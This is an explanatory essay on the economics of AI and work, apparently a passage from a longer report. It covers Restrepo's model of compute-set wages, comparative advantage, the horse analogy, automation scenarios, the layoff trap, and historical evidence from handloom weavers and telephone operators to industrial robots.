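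In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human, but they did not have to pay. *Creative destruction* (2026) tested the idea in an experimental market for games. Buyers who did not know who had designed the games were willing to pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's. Among buyers who were told, the AI's advantage was 6.0 cents, and the difference between the two groups was well within chance. This is better evidence than the survey, and it counts against any general preference for human-made products. It is weaker evidence about nursing or teaching, where the customer spends time with the person doing the work.

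Trammell himself doubts that such preferences will keep the labour share high. He suggests that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1% of US GDP, and pay in that sector makes up less than 0.6% of GDP. Advanced AI would invent new things to buy much faster. Human services also take up the customer's time, so people might turn down a free concert if a machine offered a better way to spend the evening.

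Imas replies that care and education are far larger than the arts, and that artisans lost out to factories when most households could still afford only the basic product. His claim is also narrower than Trammell's question, since he accepts that the labour share may fall and argues only that human work will remain a substantial part of rich economies. He is more worried about developing countries, which often depend on making standard goods for richer ones.

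### If machines can do the new tasks too

Susskind objects that people may not be the best choice for the new work. This objection applies most directly to reinstatement, which would stop if AI could learn each new occupation as soon as it appeared. The productivity effect would still make the economy richer, but producing the extra output would require human work only where some tasks were still left to people.

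Workers could end up with nearly all income even if only a few tasks were left for them to do. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if machines never take over the last 3% of tasks, the share of income going to capital eventually falls to zero, because whatever machines make becomes almost free. If machines eventually do every task, capital's share rises to 100%. Yet when the simulations follow the past pattern of American business, economic growth looks almost the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from decades of steady growth which future we were heading for.

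Jones and Tonetti list rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport among the tasks that people may keep for decades. The electrician's job is safe only until a robot can do it well enough. The footballer's job could last longer, because crowds would still want to watch a person even if a robot could play perfectly, and people may also prefer a human kindergarten teacher. If machines can do everything, this preference for a person is the only part of the case that does not depend on people being better or cheaper at something.

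How much the remaining human work would be worth is very uncertain. The US labour share was 58% in 2019. If it shrank to the 0.6% of GDP that now goes to workers in arts, entertainment and recreation, output would have to grow about a hundredfold for workers' total pay to match today's. If people also insisted on human teachers, nurses and carers, and the labour share settled at 20%, output would only have to triple.

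## The case that work could lose its value

People might keep their jobs even after AI had learned to do all of them, but their pay would then depend on what it cost to run AI to do the same work. In the model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), wages stop keeping up with economic growth, and labour's share of income tends to zero even though people go on working. Restrepo helped to develop the theory of displacement and reinstatement, and has sat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic since May 2025.

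### How the price of compute would set wages

Restrepo assumes that the stock of compute keeps growing without limit and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough compute. Restrepo counts the energy that machines need for physical work as part of compute. Under these assumptions, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is *X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*, where *L* is the work people do, *Q* is the compute devoted to it and *α* is the compute needed to replace one worker. Before AGI, *α* is infinite for many kinds of work, so extra compute can't help with them.

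He then separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work. The amount of supplementary work can stay the same while the rest of the economy grows, and its price won't rise without limit. His examples include hospitality, crafts, the courts and, he suspects, academic economics.

AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work, because any part that only people could do would hold up everything else. Human tasks then no longer limit output, and a worker's value depends on how much compute it would take to replace her. Suppose it takes two units of compute to replace a nurse. A hospital that employs her frees two units for use elsewhere, so she adds as much to output as two more units would. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is *Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*), where *Q* is the available compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace the whole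 workforce, and *A* is the output from one unit.

The plus sign is bad for workers because it means that, in Restrepo's limit, more compute adds to output without making anyone's work more valuable. The nurse earns 2*A*, however large *Q* becomes. In today's economy, by contrast, more equipment usually makes each worker more productive, as a second oven does for a baker. People in supplementary jobs that haven't been automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, since employers would otherwise automate those jobs too.

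Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, so his model leaves little room for customers who insist on a person. He asks whether you would still visit a human therapist if a tireless team of superhuman ones knew you perfectly, and perhaps you wouldn't. But Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in a published reply titled *Discussion*, find it hard to imagine compute replacing athletes. They point out that output can keep growing as long as machines do enough kinds of work, even if they don't do everything. The exception matters more for wages, because the cost of a robot footballer doesn't limit what a human one can earn.

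### A hundred workers and a growing stock of compute

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, one unit of compute can replace each of them, and each unit yields $60,000 of output a year.

| Units of compute | Total output | Wage | Workers' total pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $12 million | $60,000 | $6 million | 50% |
| 1,000 | $66 million | $60,000 | $6 million | 9% |
| 10,000 | $606 million | $60,000 | $6 million | 1% |

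Output rises fiftyfold from the first row to the last, and all of the increase goes to the owners of compute. The wages are real, meaning they are measured in what they can buy, so falling prices give workers no further gain.

Suppose that 50 of the workers are builders and 50 are accountants, and that every $120,000 of output takes a year of building and a year of accountancy. At first, one unit of compute can do a year of either kind of work. Then better software cuts the compute needed for accountancy by 90%. A year of both kinds of work now takes 1.1 units of compute instead of two, so each unit yields about $109,000. A builder still saves a whole unit and earns about $109,000, while an accountant saves a tenth of a unit and earns about $10,900.

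Total pay is still $6 million, so the average wage doesn't show how badly half the workforce has done. An accountant who could retrain as a builder would earn the builder's wage, because in Restrepo's model a person's wage depends on the most compute-intensive work they can do. The people most at risk are those whose only skill takes little computing power to copy. Years of training would not protect them, since work that is hard for a person to learn may be easy for a computer.

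The wage in the table stays constant only because technology does not improve. When Restrepo lets AI do research too, new knowledge makes both compute and workers more productive. Suppose compute grows by 30% a year, and *β*, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, is 3. In his equations, technology then grows by 30%/3 = 10% a year, wages grow at the same rate, and output grows by 40%. Pay would double about every seven years, but the labour share would still go to zero.

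We are a long way from that limit. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can together perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and that one human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, the computers are equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. This comparison is rough, because a program may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

### Why comparative advantage sets no floor under pay

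People who expect good jobs to survive even very capable AI usually cite comparative advantage. Smith (2024), in the blog post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that people may always have well-paid work if something limits the total amount of AI but does not limit people. The limits he suggests are a shortage of compute and restrictions on how much land and energy data centres may use.

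Suppose a unit of compute can do drug research worth $1,000 an hour or write 20 business reports an hour. A person can't do the research but can write one report an hour. Using the compute for a report means giving up $50 of research, so a customer will pay a person up to $50 to write it. Her comparative advantage in reports earns her a decent wage. But if better software lets the same unit write 200 reports an hour, each one costs only $5 of lost research. She still has a comparative advantage in reports and can still find work writing them, but for only $5 an hour. Her pay would also fall to $5 if the software stayed the same but compute became so plentiful that its next best use was worth $100 an hour instead of $1,000.

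Comparative advantage gives people work to do but doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that no economic law ensures a job for everyone who wants one. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) considers it possible that wages will fall too low to live on, although average wages have risen through two centuries of automation.

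Restrepo also rejects the idea that people and AI would each specialise, as two countries might when they trade, because AI has to do some of every kind of bottleneck work. The better comparison is a small country trading with a huge one. The huge country makes both of the goods they trade, and its costs set the prices at which the small one can sell.

Smith's argument depends mostly on his condition that AI is limited. Such a limit does protect wages, because it keeps compute too valuable to spend on work people can do. But compute may not stay scarce, and a government in an AI race might be reluctant to restrict data centres.

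### What happened to horses

Leontief's horses show how completely a kind of labour can lose its value. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015) reports that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even though railways and the telegraph had taken over some of their work. After cars and tractors arrived, the number fell by at least 85%, to about 3 million horses by 1960. Sixty years of growth had been a poor guide to how later machines would affect the demand for horses.

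Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, uses the same history to show that productivity figures can mislead. As tractors replaced horses, the harvest per remaining horse rose, so horses seemed to become more productive while farmers were getting rid of them. Similarly, a million long-distance telephone calls once took several thousand operators and, thirty years later, only a few dozen. Output per operator rose as their numbers fell, and would become infinite when the last one left. Leontief thought that a drastic wage cut could delay such replacement but not stop it, because the machines would keep improving.

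The comparison with horses fails for income, as opposed to wages, because people, unlike horses, can own machines. Brynjolfsson and McAfee emphasise that people can also vote for a share of what machines produce, restrict technologies that destroy jobs, or revolt. Leontief himself wrote that "human beings are not horses", since they can reason and vote. He wanted shorter working weeks, with government support to keep up family incomes.

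These differences help only people who can use them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5% of its wealth. Most people would therefore depend on their votes, and Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI companies could turn their wealth into overwhelming political power. The horse comparison is a fair warning about the labour market, but we can't infer from it whether people without valuable work would be poor.

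### Whether workers would end up poorer than today

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up worse off than they were before AGI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. For example, if a cheap robot waiter pushed the restaurant workers' pay below its original level, they could leave, cook and serve by hand, and each make half a meal an hour again.

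But they would need a kitchen and somewhere to put it. If automated businesses can pay more for the site, the old way of working becomes more expensive. Similarly, horses could not carry on as before when tractors arrived, because they needed land that its owners could use more profitably. Restrepo accepts that his argument breaks down when production depends on other finite resources. He thinks the damage would be limited, because AGI would also help expand the supply of resources such as land and energy.

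Thompson and colleagues are less confident because other resources, such as rare earth minerals, could limit growth however much compute there is. They also object that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute at all, whereas today's workers already benefit from working alongside machines. Someone who gained from the first half of automation could lose from the second, particularly if AI takes over the most expert part of the job.

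In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate how large that loss could be. They rank tasks by complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines take over increasingly complex tasks. Displacing workers lowers wages, while investing in more machines raises them. The outcome depends on which happens faster and on whether machines eventually take over every task.

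| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, for ever | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
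| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then hard ones slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 20 and 5 years come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the table can't reliably show when wages would fall. The size of the fall in wages is more informative. With Korinek and Suh's settings, each worker earns about 1.4 units of output at the start and 0.5 after full automation, or 64% less. The same workers would also earn 0.5 with no machines at all. Restrepo can therefore be right that workers end up no poorer than in a world without machines, while Thompson and colleagues are right that they could end up much poorer than today. The settings are only illustrative, and they leave out the advances in technology that raise wages in Restrepo's version with AI research. Korinek and Suh also find that automating research can raise pay.

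The bout of automation shows that a collapse in wages need not be permanent, although workers wait nine years for their pay to rise. The outlook is worse when Korinek and Suh add a scarce resource that receives 10% of income to the business-as-usual scenario. Wages then peak after about ten years. After 25 years labour is no longer scarce, and a worker earns no more than the machine that could replace her. Some tasks always remain that only people can do, but they protect wages less than they seem to, because the scarce resource stops investors from adding machines fast enough to keep human work valuable.

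How suddenly pay falls depends on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that if compute is the limit, total wages rise throughout the transition and workers move gradually out of automated tasks. If compute is plentiful and algorithms are the limit, the wage for a skill can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that made that skill scarce.

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will grow as fast as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessors improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but only 4% a year in 2015–2018, though the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. They also cite an estimate that for many visual tasks it would be cheaper to employ people for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The estimate covers only computer vision, so it is weak evidence about AI that can do many kinds of work. Wages could also fall even if chips improve slowly, because better algorithms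 reduce the compute needed to replace a worker, as they did in the case of the accountants. From 2014 to 2023, better algorithms did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed only a 45-fold gain.

### Whether automation still needs workers as customers or savers

Another objection is that people without wages can't buy what the machines make. Companies would be ruining their own market, so they should stop automating well before most people lost their jobs.

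*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies might not stop laying off workers. Suppose AI can do a worker's $100 job for $30, laid-off workers replace 30% of their lost income through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each layoff then saves the company $70 but also lowers the worker's income by $70, which reduces the industry's sales by $35. If seven similar companies share the market, the company that lays off the worker loses only $5 of those sales, and the other six lose the remaining $30.

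Each company therefore automates more than is best for the companies as a whole. With these costs and very many competitors, they automate twice as much as is best. The result is worse if AI costs $80 instead of $30 and is equally easy to introduce everywhere. Each company then gains $15 by replacing a worker, whatever the others do, but when all seven do it, each ends up $15 worse off per job. No company gains by holding back, even though all of them can foresee this loss.

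This undermines the idea that companies will protect their customers' incomes out of self-interest. In the model, the price falls until buyers take everything, so companies lose profit rather than being left with unsold goods. The loss shrinks if the owners spend their gains. In the first example, they would have to spend half of each layoff's savings on the same industry's products to replace the missing $35. In the second, even spending all $20 would not be enough.

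The model's main weakness is that it covers only one industry over one period. Money that owners don't spend in that industry drops out of the model, though in reality they could buy something else or invest in more machines. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that adding more industries would make the problem larger, because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. That is true, but owners would also spend in those other industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their result as a structural vulnerability, and they accept that it may be too small to detect if laid-off workers find new jobs quickly.

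Workers also supply savings that help pay for new machines. If automation reduced their incomes enough, there could be too little money to fund more of it. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation would stop depending on workers' savings. They treat AI as "artificial labour", which does the work of people but which investors can own and multiply like machines. Automation reaches "breakaway" when the owners of machines and artificial labour save enough to maintain the existing stock and keep automating.

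Suppose output is $100, of which workers earn $40 and owners $60. If the owners save half their income, they have $30 to invest. Automation that costs $25 has broken away because owners can fund it alone, while automation that costs $35 still needs workers' savings. Breakaway can happen even if machines can't do everything and aren't very good. In the model, more automation can help cause breakaway while reducing output, if it moves enough income from workers to owners who save.

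More artificial labour can raise or lower workers' total income, depending on how easily it can replace them. If physical capital receives a third of income, workers gain when the elasticity of substitution between artificial and human labour is below 3 and lose when it is above 3.

The number of jobs can also fall much more slowly than the number of tasks that need a human. Edhan and Hellman assume that a job keeps a human worker until machines can do all of its core tasks. If machines can do 90% of tasks, spread at random, only 10% of jobs with one core task still need a person, but 41% of jobs with five core tasks do. If machines can do 99% of tasks, about 5% of the five-task jobs still need a person. Pay in the last human jobs could even rise while workers' total income fell to zero, so very high pay for a few people would not show that work in general had kept its value.

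Edhan and Hellman assume fixed saving rates and leave out demand shortages, so they can't rule out a slump along the way. If owners saved without investing, sales would fall and machines would stand idle. But if owners invest $30 of their $60 and spend the rest on themselves, they buy everything their share of the economy produces. The customers Musk expects AI companies to look for could be other companies and a few rich owners.

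## Two centuries of mechanisation: jobs, wages and hours

People in industrial countries earn many times what their ancestors did two centuries ago, and most working-age adults still have jobs. This is the best evidence that work will not run out. But some workers fared very badly because of machines that made later generations richer, and the averages don't show this.

### The handloom weavers

Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century but only 300 by about 1795, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). People still wove by hand, usually at home, so cheap yarn created a huge demand for weavers, and many former spinners took up weaving. In the trade's best years, from about 1780 to 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings in a four-day week. Workers had rioted against spinning machines in 1779,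 but those protests died out once displaced spinners found other work.

Then factory owners began to install power looms.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Their weekly pay | Cotton factory workers | Their weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 20 shillings | 90,000 | 10 shillings |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 8 shillings | 126,000 | 10 shillings |

Adjusted for prices, a handloom weaver's pay more than halved in 14 years. Yet the number of weavers rose by about 30%, so the trade would have seemed to be thriving if judged by jobs alone. Weavers stayed partly because they valued their independence and partly because they had few alternatives. Weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, many of them women and children, and no other industry nearby was booming.

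Power looms can't have been the only cause of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Piece rates were falling soon after 1800, and in 1813 Britain still had only 2,400 power looms against 212,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, so an influx of newcomers probably pushed pay down before the machines did. By 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms, and pay had no hope of recovering.

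Some textile workers fought back by breaking machines. The Luddites, named after a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, began with knitting frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811. The attacks spread to shearing machines in Yorkshire and power looms in Lancashire, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The Lancashire weavers were right that the machines threatened their pay, although "Luddite" is now an insult for people who fail to understand technology.

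### Why Ricardo changed his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he withdrew that opinion in a chapter he added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, where he called the replacement of workers by machines "often very injurious" to them.

He imagined an employer with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to spend on wages. Each year the workers produce £15,000 of food and other necessities, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the employer has half of them build a machine instead, so they produce only £7,500 of necessities. After he takes his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages, 58% less than before. The machine then lets this smaller workforce produce £7,500 a year, which covers their wages and the same profit. The employer is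 no worse off, but his business produces half as much and many of his workers have lost their jobs.

The example shows that what is profitable for an employer can be bad for workers, but total output falls in the example, and people do not expect AI to reduce output. Ricardo accepted that everyone could gain if output rose enough, and that employers would eventually hire more people with money they saved from higher profits. But he thought the demand for labour could fall even when output rose, as when a farmer replaces men with horses. He still opposed discouraging machinery, because investors would then take their money abroad.

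Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers probably changed David Ricardo's mind about machinery. He had rejected a similar argument from the economist John Barton in 1817, but he later entered Parliament and sat on a committee that heard evidence that many labourers could not live on their wages. Nobody has found a document in which he gives this reason, so it remains a plausible guess.

### Engels' pause and the dispute over it

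The effect of early industrialisation on British workers as a whole is harder to establish than its effect on the weavers. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845.

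In Allen's explanation, new technology increased the demand for capital, which raised profits. Owners saved part of those profits and invested them in more mills, machines and railways. Around the middle of the nineteenth century, this investment brought the stock of capital up to what the technology required, and wages began to rise with productivity, but by then someone who had started work in 1780 would have been old or dead.

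*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) disputes much of this. Crafts calculates that Allen's method should have given a 39% rise in output per worker, and notes that estimates of real wages vary widely. The 12% comes from the historian Charles Feinstein. Allen's own index of living costs gives a higher figure, and the economic historian Gregory Clark's estimate is higher still. In *Unreal wages*, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf used payments to workers hired by the year, so they did not have to guess how many days a labourer worked.

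| Source of estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen's price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Wages lagged far behind output on the first two estimates and slightly behind on the third, but grew faster than output on Clark's. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher estimates.

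Crafts's main objection concerns labour's share of national income, and it holds even with Feinstein's money wages. Suppose a mill pays a worker 10 shillings a week, and the price of cloth halves while the price of bread stays the same. Her wage buys no more bread, but the mill has to sell twice as much cloth to pay it. Living costs are the right measure for her standard of living, but labour's share depends on the prices of what the economy produces. Using those prices, Crafts finds that the share rose from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44%. Profits still grew as a share of income, but mostly at the expense of landowners.

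Crafts also emphasises how slowly the economy grew. Output per worker rose by a little under 0.4% a year in the six decades after 1770, while the population grew unusually fast. He estimates that in earlier times, population growth that fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter. So the pause is a poor precedent for the economy Amodei fears, where growth is very fast and workers get little of it. The collapse of the weavers' pay is much better established than the pause, because it appears in wage records, piece rates and evidence to Parliament.

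The average real wage may have stayed flat more than once while output per worker grew. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, finds two such periods in four centuries of British and American history, one from 1770 to 1840 and another that began around 1970.

### The slow move out of farming

About three quarters of American workers farmed in 1800. According to the US Department of Agriculture, the share was 41% in 1900, 21.5% in 1930, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 2% in 2000. Factories, shops, offices, schools and hospitals took on the workers whom farms no longer needed.

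The decline of farm work shows that an economy can replace a very large share of its jobs, but it took a long time. The farm share of jobs fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year on average in the twentieth century, and by about 0.65 points a year in its fastest phase, between 1900 and 1930. Much of the change could happen as farmers retired and their children chose other work. If AI removed the same share of jobs in 20 years, people would have to change work in the middle of their careers.

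No single invention caused the fall in farm labour. *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the market strategist Tom Lee credits flash-frozen food, invented in the 1920s, with cutting farm labour from 30–40% of the workforce to 2–5%. But the share had already fallen to 21.5% by 1930, when frozen food had barely reached the shops.

### What happened to the telephone operators

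Unlike farm employment figures, a study of American telephone operators follows individuals, so it can show whether the people who lost their work were the ones who found something better. In 1920 operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and about 4% of young, white, American-born working women did this job. The telephone company AT&T then began introducing dial telephones and mechanical switches, usually converting a small city all at once.

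Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used census records for 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched to dial telephone service by 1940. They compared changes in cities that switched with changes in cities that had not yet switched. Individual women were harder to follow because most changed their surname when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They also traced neighbours of a similar age and background who had other jobs.

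After a switch, the number of young operators in a city fell by 50% to 80%. Ten years later, the switch had made women who had been operators over the age of 25 about 7 percentage points less likely to be working. Former operators of any age who still had jobs were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. In a government survey, 51 of 78 displaced operators had work again a year after losing their jobs, but many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

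Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better, and were as likely to have a job as young women had been before it. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the shares in secretarial and restaurant work rose by 0.5 and 0.8 points. The youngest women tended to work in restaurants, which paid less.

The finding is uncertain. The estimated change in young women's overall employment rate is close to zero, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 percentage points to a rise of about 0.9. The loss of operator jobs alone would have lowered the rate by only 0.7 points. So a complete recovery fits the data best, but we can't firmly rule out that there was no recovery at all. Similarly, Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in wages, but could have missed one of up to 10%.

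The recovery seems to have happened because employers found new uses for the available workers. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. This fits what Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement, though restaurant work did not show the same pattern. Cheaper telephone calls can't explain the recovery, since telephone companies usually raised their charges after the switch, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year.

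Recovery also depended on the economy. In the cities hit hardest by the Great Depression, young women's employment did fall after the switch.

### Why the 15-hour week did not arrive

In 1930 Keynes predicted that within a century living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher and people would need to work only about 15 hours a week. He was right about income, since real income per person is now roughly five times its 1930 level in Britain and seven times in the United States. But according to the economics website Econlib, Americans still worked an average of 34.2 hours a week in 2024, or 42 if they had full-time jobs, compared with about 47 in Keynes's day. The fall from 47 hours to 34.2 is only about 40% of the fall needed to reach 15, and part of it comes from more people working part-time.

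A pay rise affects hours in two opposing ways. Suppose someone earns $10 an hour and works 50 hours a week. If her pay doubles, she can earn the same $500 in 25 hours, so she can afford more time off. But each hour off now costs her $20 in lost pay, which is a reason to keep working. She might settle on 40 hours and $800, taking some of the gain as leisure and most of it as income. Keynes expected people to take much more of their gains as leisure once they had met their absolute needs.

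Keynes underestimated how much else people would want. They spent their higher incomes on things that barely existed in 1930, such as air travel and modern medicine, and on relative needs, such as a house in a better area. Econlib similarly argues that people work because of scarcity, which automation did not end. Employers also have a reason to prefer long hours when each employee brings a fixed cost, such as training or health insurance. If average wages have been flat since about 1970, as Allen finds, many workers had no increase in pay to exchange for time off.

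Weekly hours also understate how much leisure people gained. In Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok calculates that Americans worked nearly 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and work about 1,800 now, a fall of 40%. Over the same period, work fell from about 30% of a person's life to about 10%. The fall in annual hours alone would have reduced that share to 18%, and longer childhoods and retirements account for the rest.

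### Less work without unemployment

Tabarrok uses this history to argue that a large fall in the demand for labour need not be a disaster. If 40% of workers lose their jobs, total hours worked fall by as much as if everyone kept their job and moved to a three-day week. He thinks governments have more control over how work is shared than over how much of it AI removes, and suggests an "AI dividend" of extra public holidays.

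The arithmetic is right, and it shows that we can't judge whether people are better off from the amount of work alone. But someone who moves from five days a week to three needs hourly pay to rise by two thirds to keep the same income. Americans could cut their hours after 1870 because an hour of work became worth far more. If AI made an hour of work worth less, as in Restrepo's model, sharing the remaining hours would spread the loss of income among workers without reversing it.

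One worker's hours also can't simply replace another's. If AI took over accountancy but not nursing, accountants would need years of retraining before they could take over two days of a nurse's week. Tabarrok accepts that some people might become unemployable, but thinks AI is more likely to make most workers more productive, including many with few skills.

Employers may not shorten working hours when automation saves time. Lichtenberg quotes an executive at the data company Dun & Bradstreet who cut an eight-hour task to two hours and then expected 20 hours' worth of work. Competition for staff could eventually lead employers to shorten hours, but in the past workers also relied on unions and laws. The US Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, for example, led to the 40-hour week by making employers pay extra for overtime.

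### Earlier predictions that work would end

In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and self-regulating machines would soon produce almost without limit while needing fewer and fewer workers, and that the government should therefore give everyone an adequate income as a right. Musk's universal high income is a more generous version of the same idea.

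American unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, helped by a tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War. Congress had set up a commission on automation in 1964. Two years later, the commission concluded that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work as a whole, and it blamed the high unemployment of the preceding years mainly on weak demand. It still recommended a minimum income and public jobs for people who could not find work.

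Jeremy Rifkin revived the prediction in his 1995 book *The End of Work*, in which he foresaw a nearly workerless world. He expected software to remove jobs in services as well as factories, and thought the new knowledge industries would be too small to employ the people who lost them. The number of Americans with jobs rose from about 125 million in 1995 to 137 million by 2000 and 163.6 million in October 2026. The employment rate is lower than in 1995, largely because the population has aged. People between 25 and 54 were slightly more likely to have a job in 2024 than in 1995.

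Pauling's group mistook a weak economy for a permanent change, and both they and Rifkin overestimated how much of the remaining work machines could do. A computer in 1964 could run a payroll but could not look after a patient. Even in 1995, software could do little of the work in hospitals, schools and restaurants, where many of the new jobs appeared. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but a weaker reason to think that such a prediction can never come true, because the machines of the time could not do the jobs people moved into next.

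### Somewhere else to work

The workers who recovered from mechanisation had other work they could move into. Spinners could weave, farmers' children could work in factories and offices, and young women who might have been telephone operators could become typists. Handloom weavers had far fewer options, partly because machines already did most of the spinning, the work closest to their own. They are the nearest historical case to workers whose next job has also been automated. But they were only one trade, and factories and railways eventually created other work.

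We therefore can't infer from the past two centuries how workers would fare against a machine that could also do the new jobs. The mechanical switch that replaced telephone operators could not type letters or wait tables. If it had been able to do both for less money than a person, doctors and restaurants would have had little reason to hire the next cohort. Allen's explanation for the end of Engels' pause has the same limit. More capital raised wages because the mills and railways still needed people to run them.

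In 1817 Ricardo reassured Barton that no new machine entirely replaced human labour. In a letter of June 1821, he wrote that if machinery could do all the work people did, there would be "no demand for labor".

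## Computers and industrial robots since 1980

The International Federation of Robotics surveys suppliers every year about how many industrial robots each industry uses, and economists use these counts to study robots. The federation counts machines that work without an operator and that engineers can reprogram for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing, which excludes lifts and textile looms. Between 1993 and 2007 the United States added about 120,000 industrial robots, or one for every thousand workers.

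### What a robot did to an American town

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared 722 commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. There were no counts of robots in each area, so they estimated each area's exposure to robots from its local industries. Suppose carmakers across the country add 50 robots per thousand workers and other employers add none. A town where 20% of workers build cars then has an exposure of 10 robots per thousand workers, and a town where 2% do has an exposure of 1. If employment falls more in the first town, robots may be the reason.

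Car plants might also lose workers because American cars sell badly. To separate this from the effect of robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at which industries were adopting robots in Europe, where American sales problems should matter much less. They also accounted for Chinese imports, and found that the exposed areas had not already been declining between 1970 and 1990. Leaving out Detroit, the most exposed area, did not change the result.

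Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2020 paper "Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77%, compared with areas that got no robots. The fall in employment amounts to about six jobs per robot, including jobs in shops and construction, which lost business when factory workers lost their pay.

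The national loss should be smaller, because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods and from the profits. Using a model to include these gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the employment rate falls by 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages fall by 0.42%. For 120,000 robots, that comes to about 400,000 jobs, or 0.3% of American employment in 2000. The national estimate is less certain than the local one because it depends on the model's assumptions, such as that robots cut costs by about 30%.

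When they extend the period to 2014, the local employment loss shrinks to 0.25 points but the wage loss grows to 1.1%, so counting only jobs would leave out much of the harm. They suggest that lower pay may have brought some of the jobs back.

### Why the German results differ

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Robots at Work* (2018), a study of 17 developed countries. They estimate that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1993 and 2007, or about 5% over the whole period. They found no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it fell. But as they explain in an article for LSE, their data cover 14 industries, most of them in manufacturing. Their comparison can therefore miss effects on other local businesses, such as a barber who loses customers when a nearby factory automates.

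Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used much the same method as Acemoglu and Restrepo on 402 German areas. They also used social security records to follow individual workers from job to job.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1990–2007 | 1994–2014 |
| Robots added per thousand workers | About 1 | About 4.6 |
| Local factory jobs per extra robot | Fell | −1.7 |
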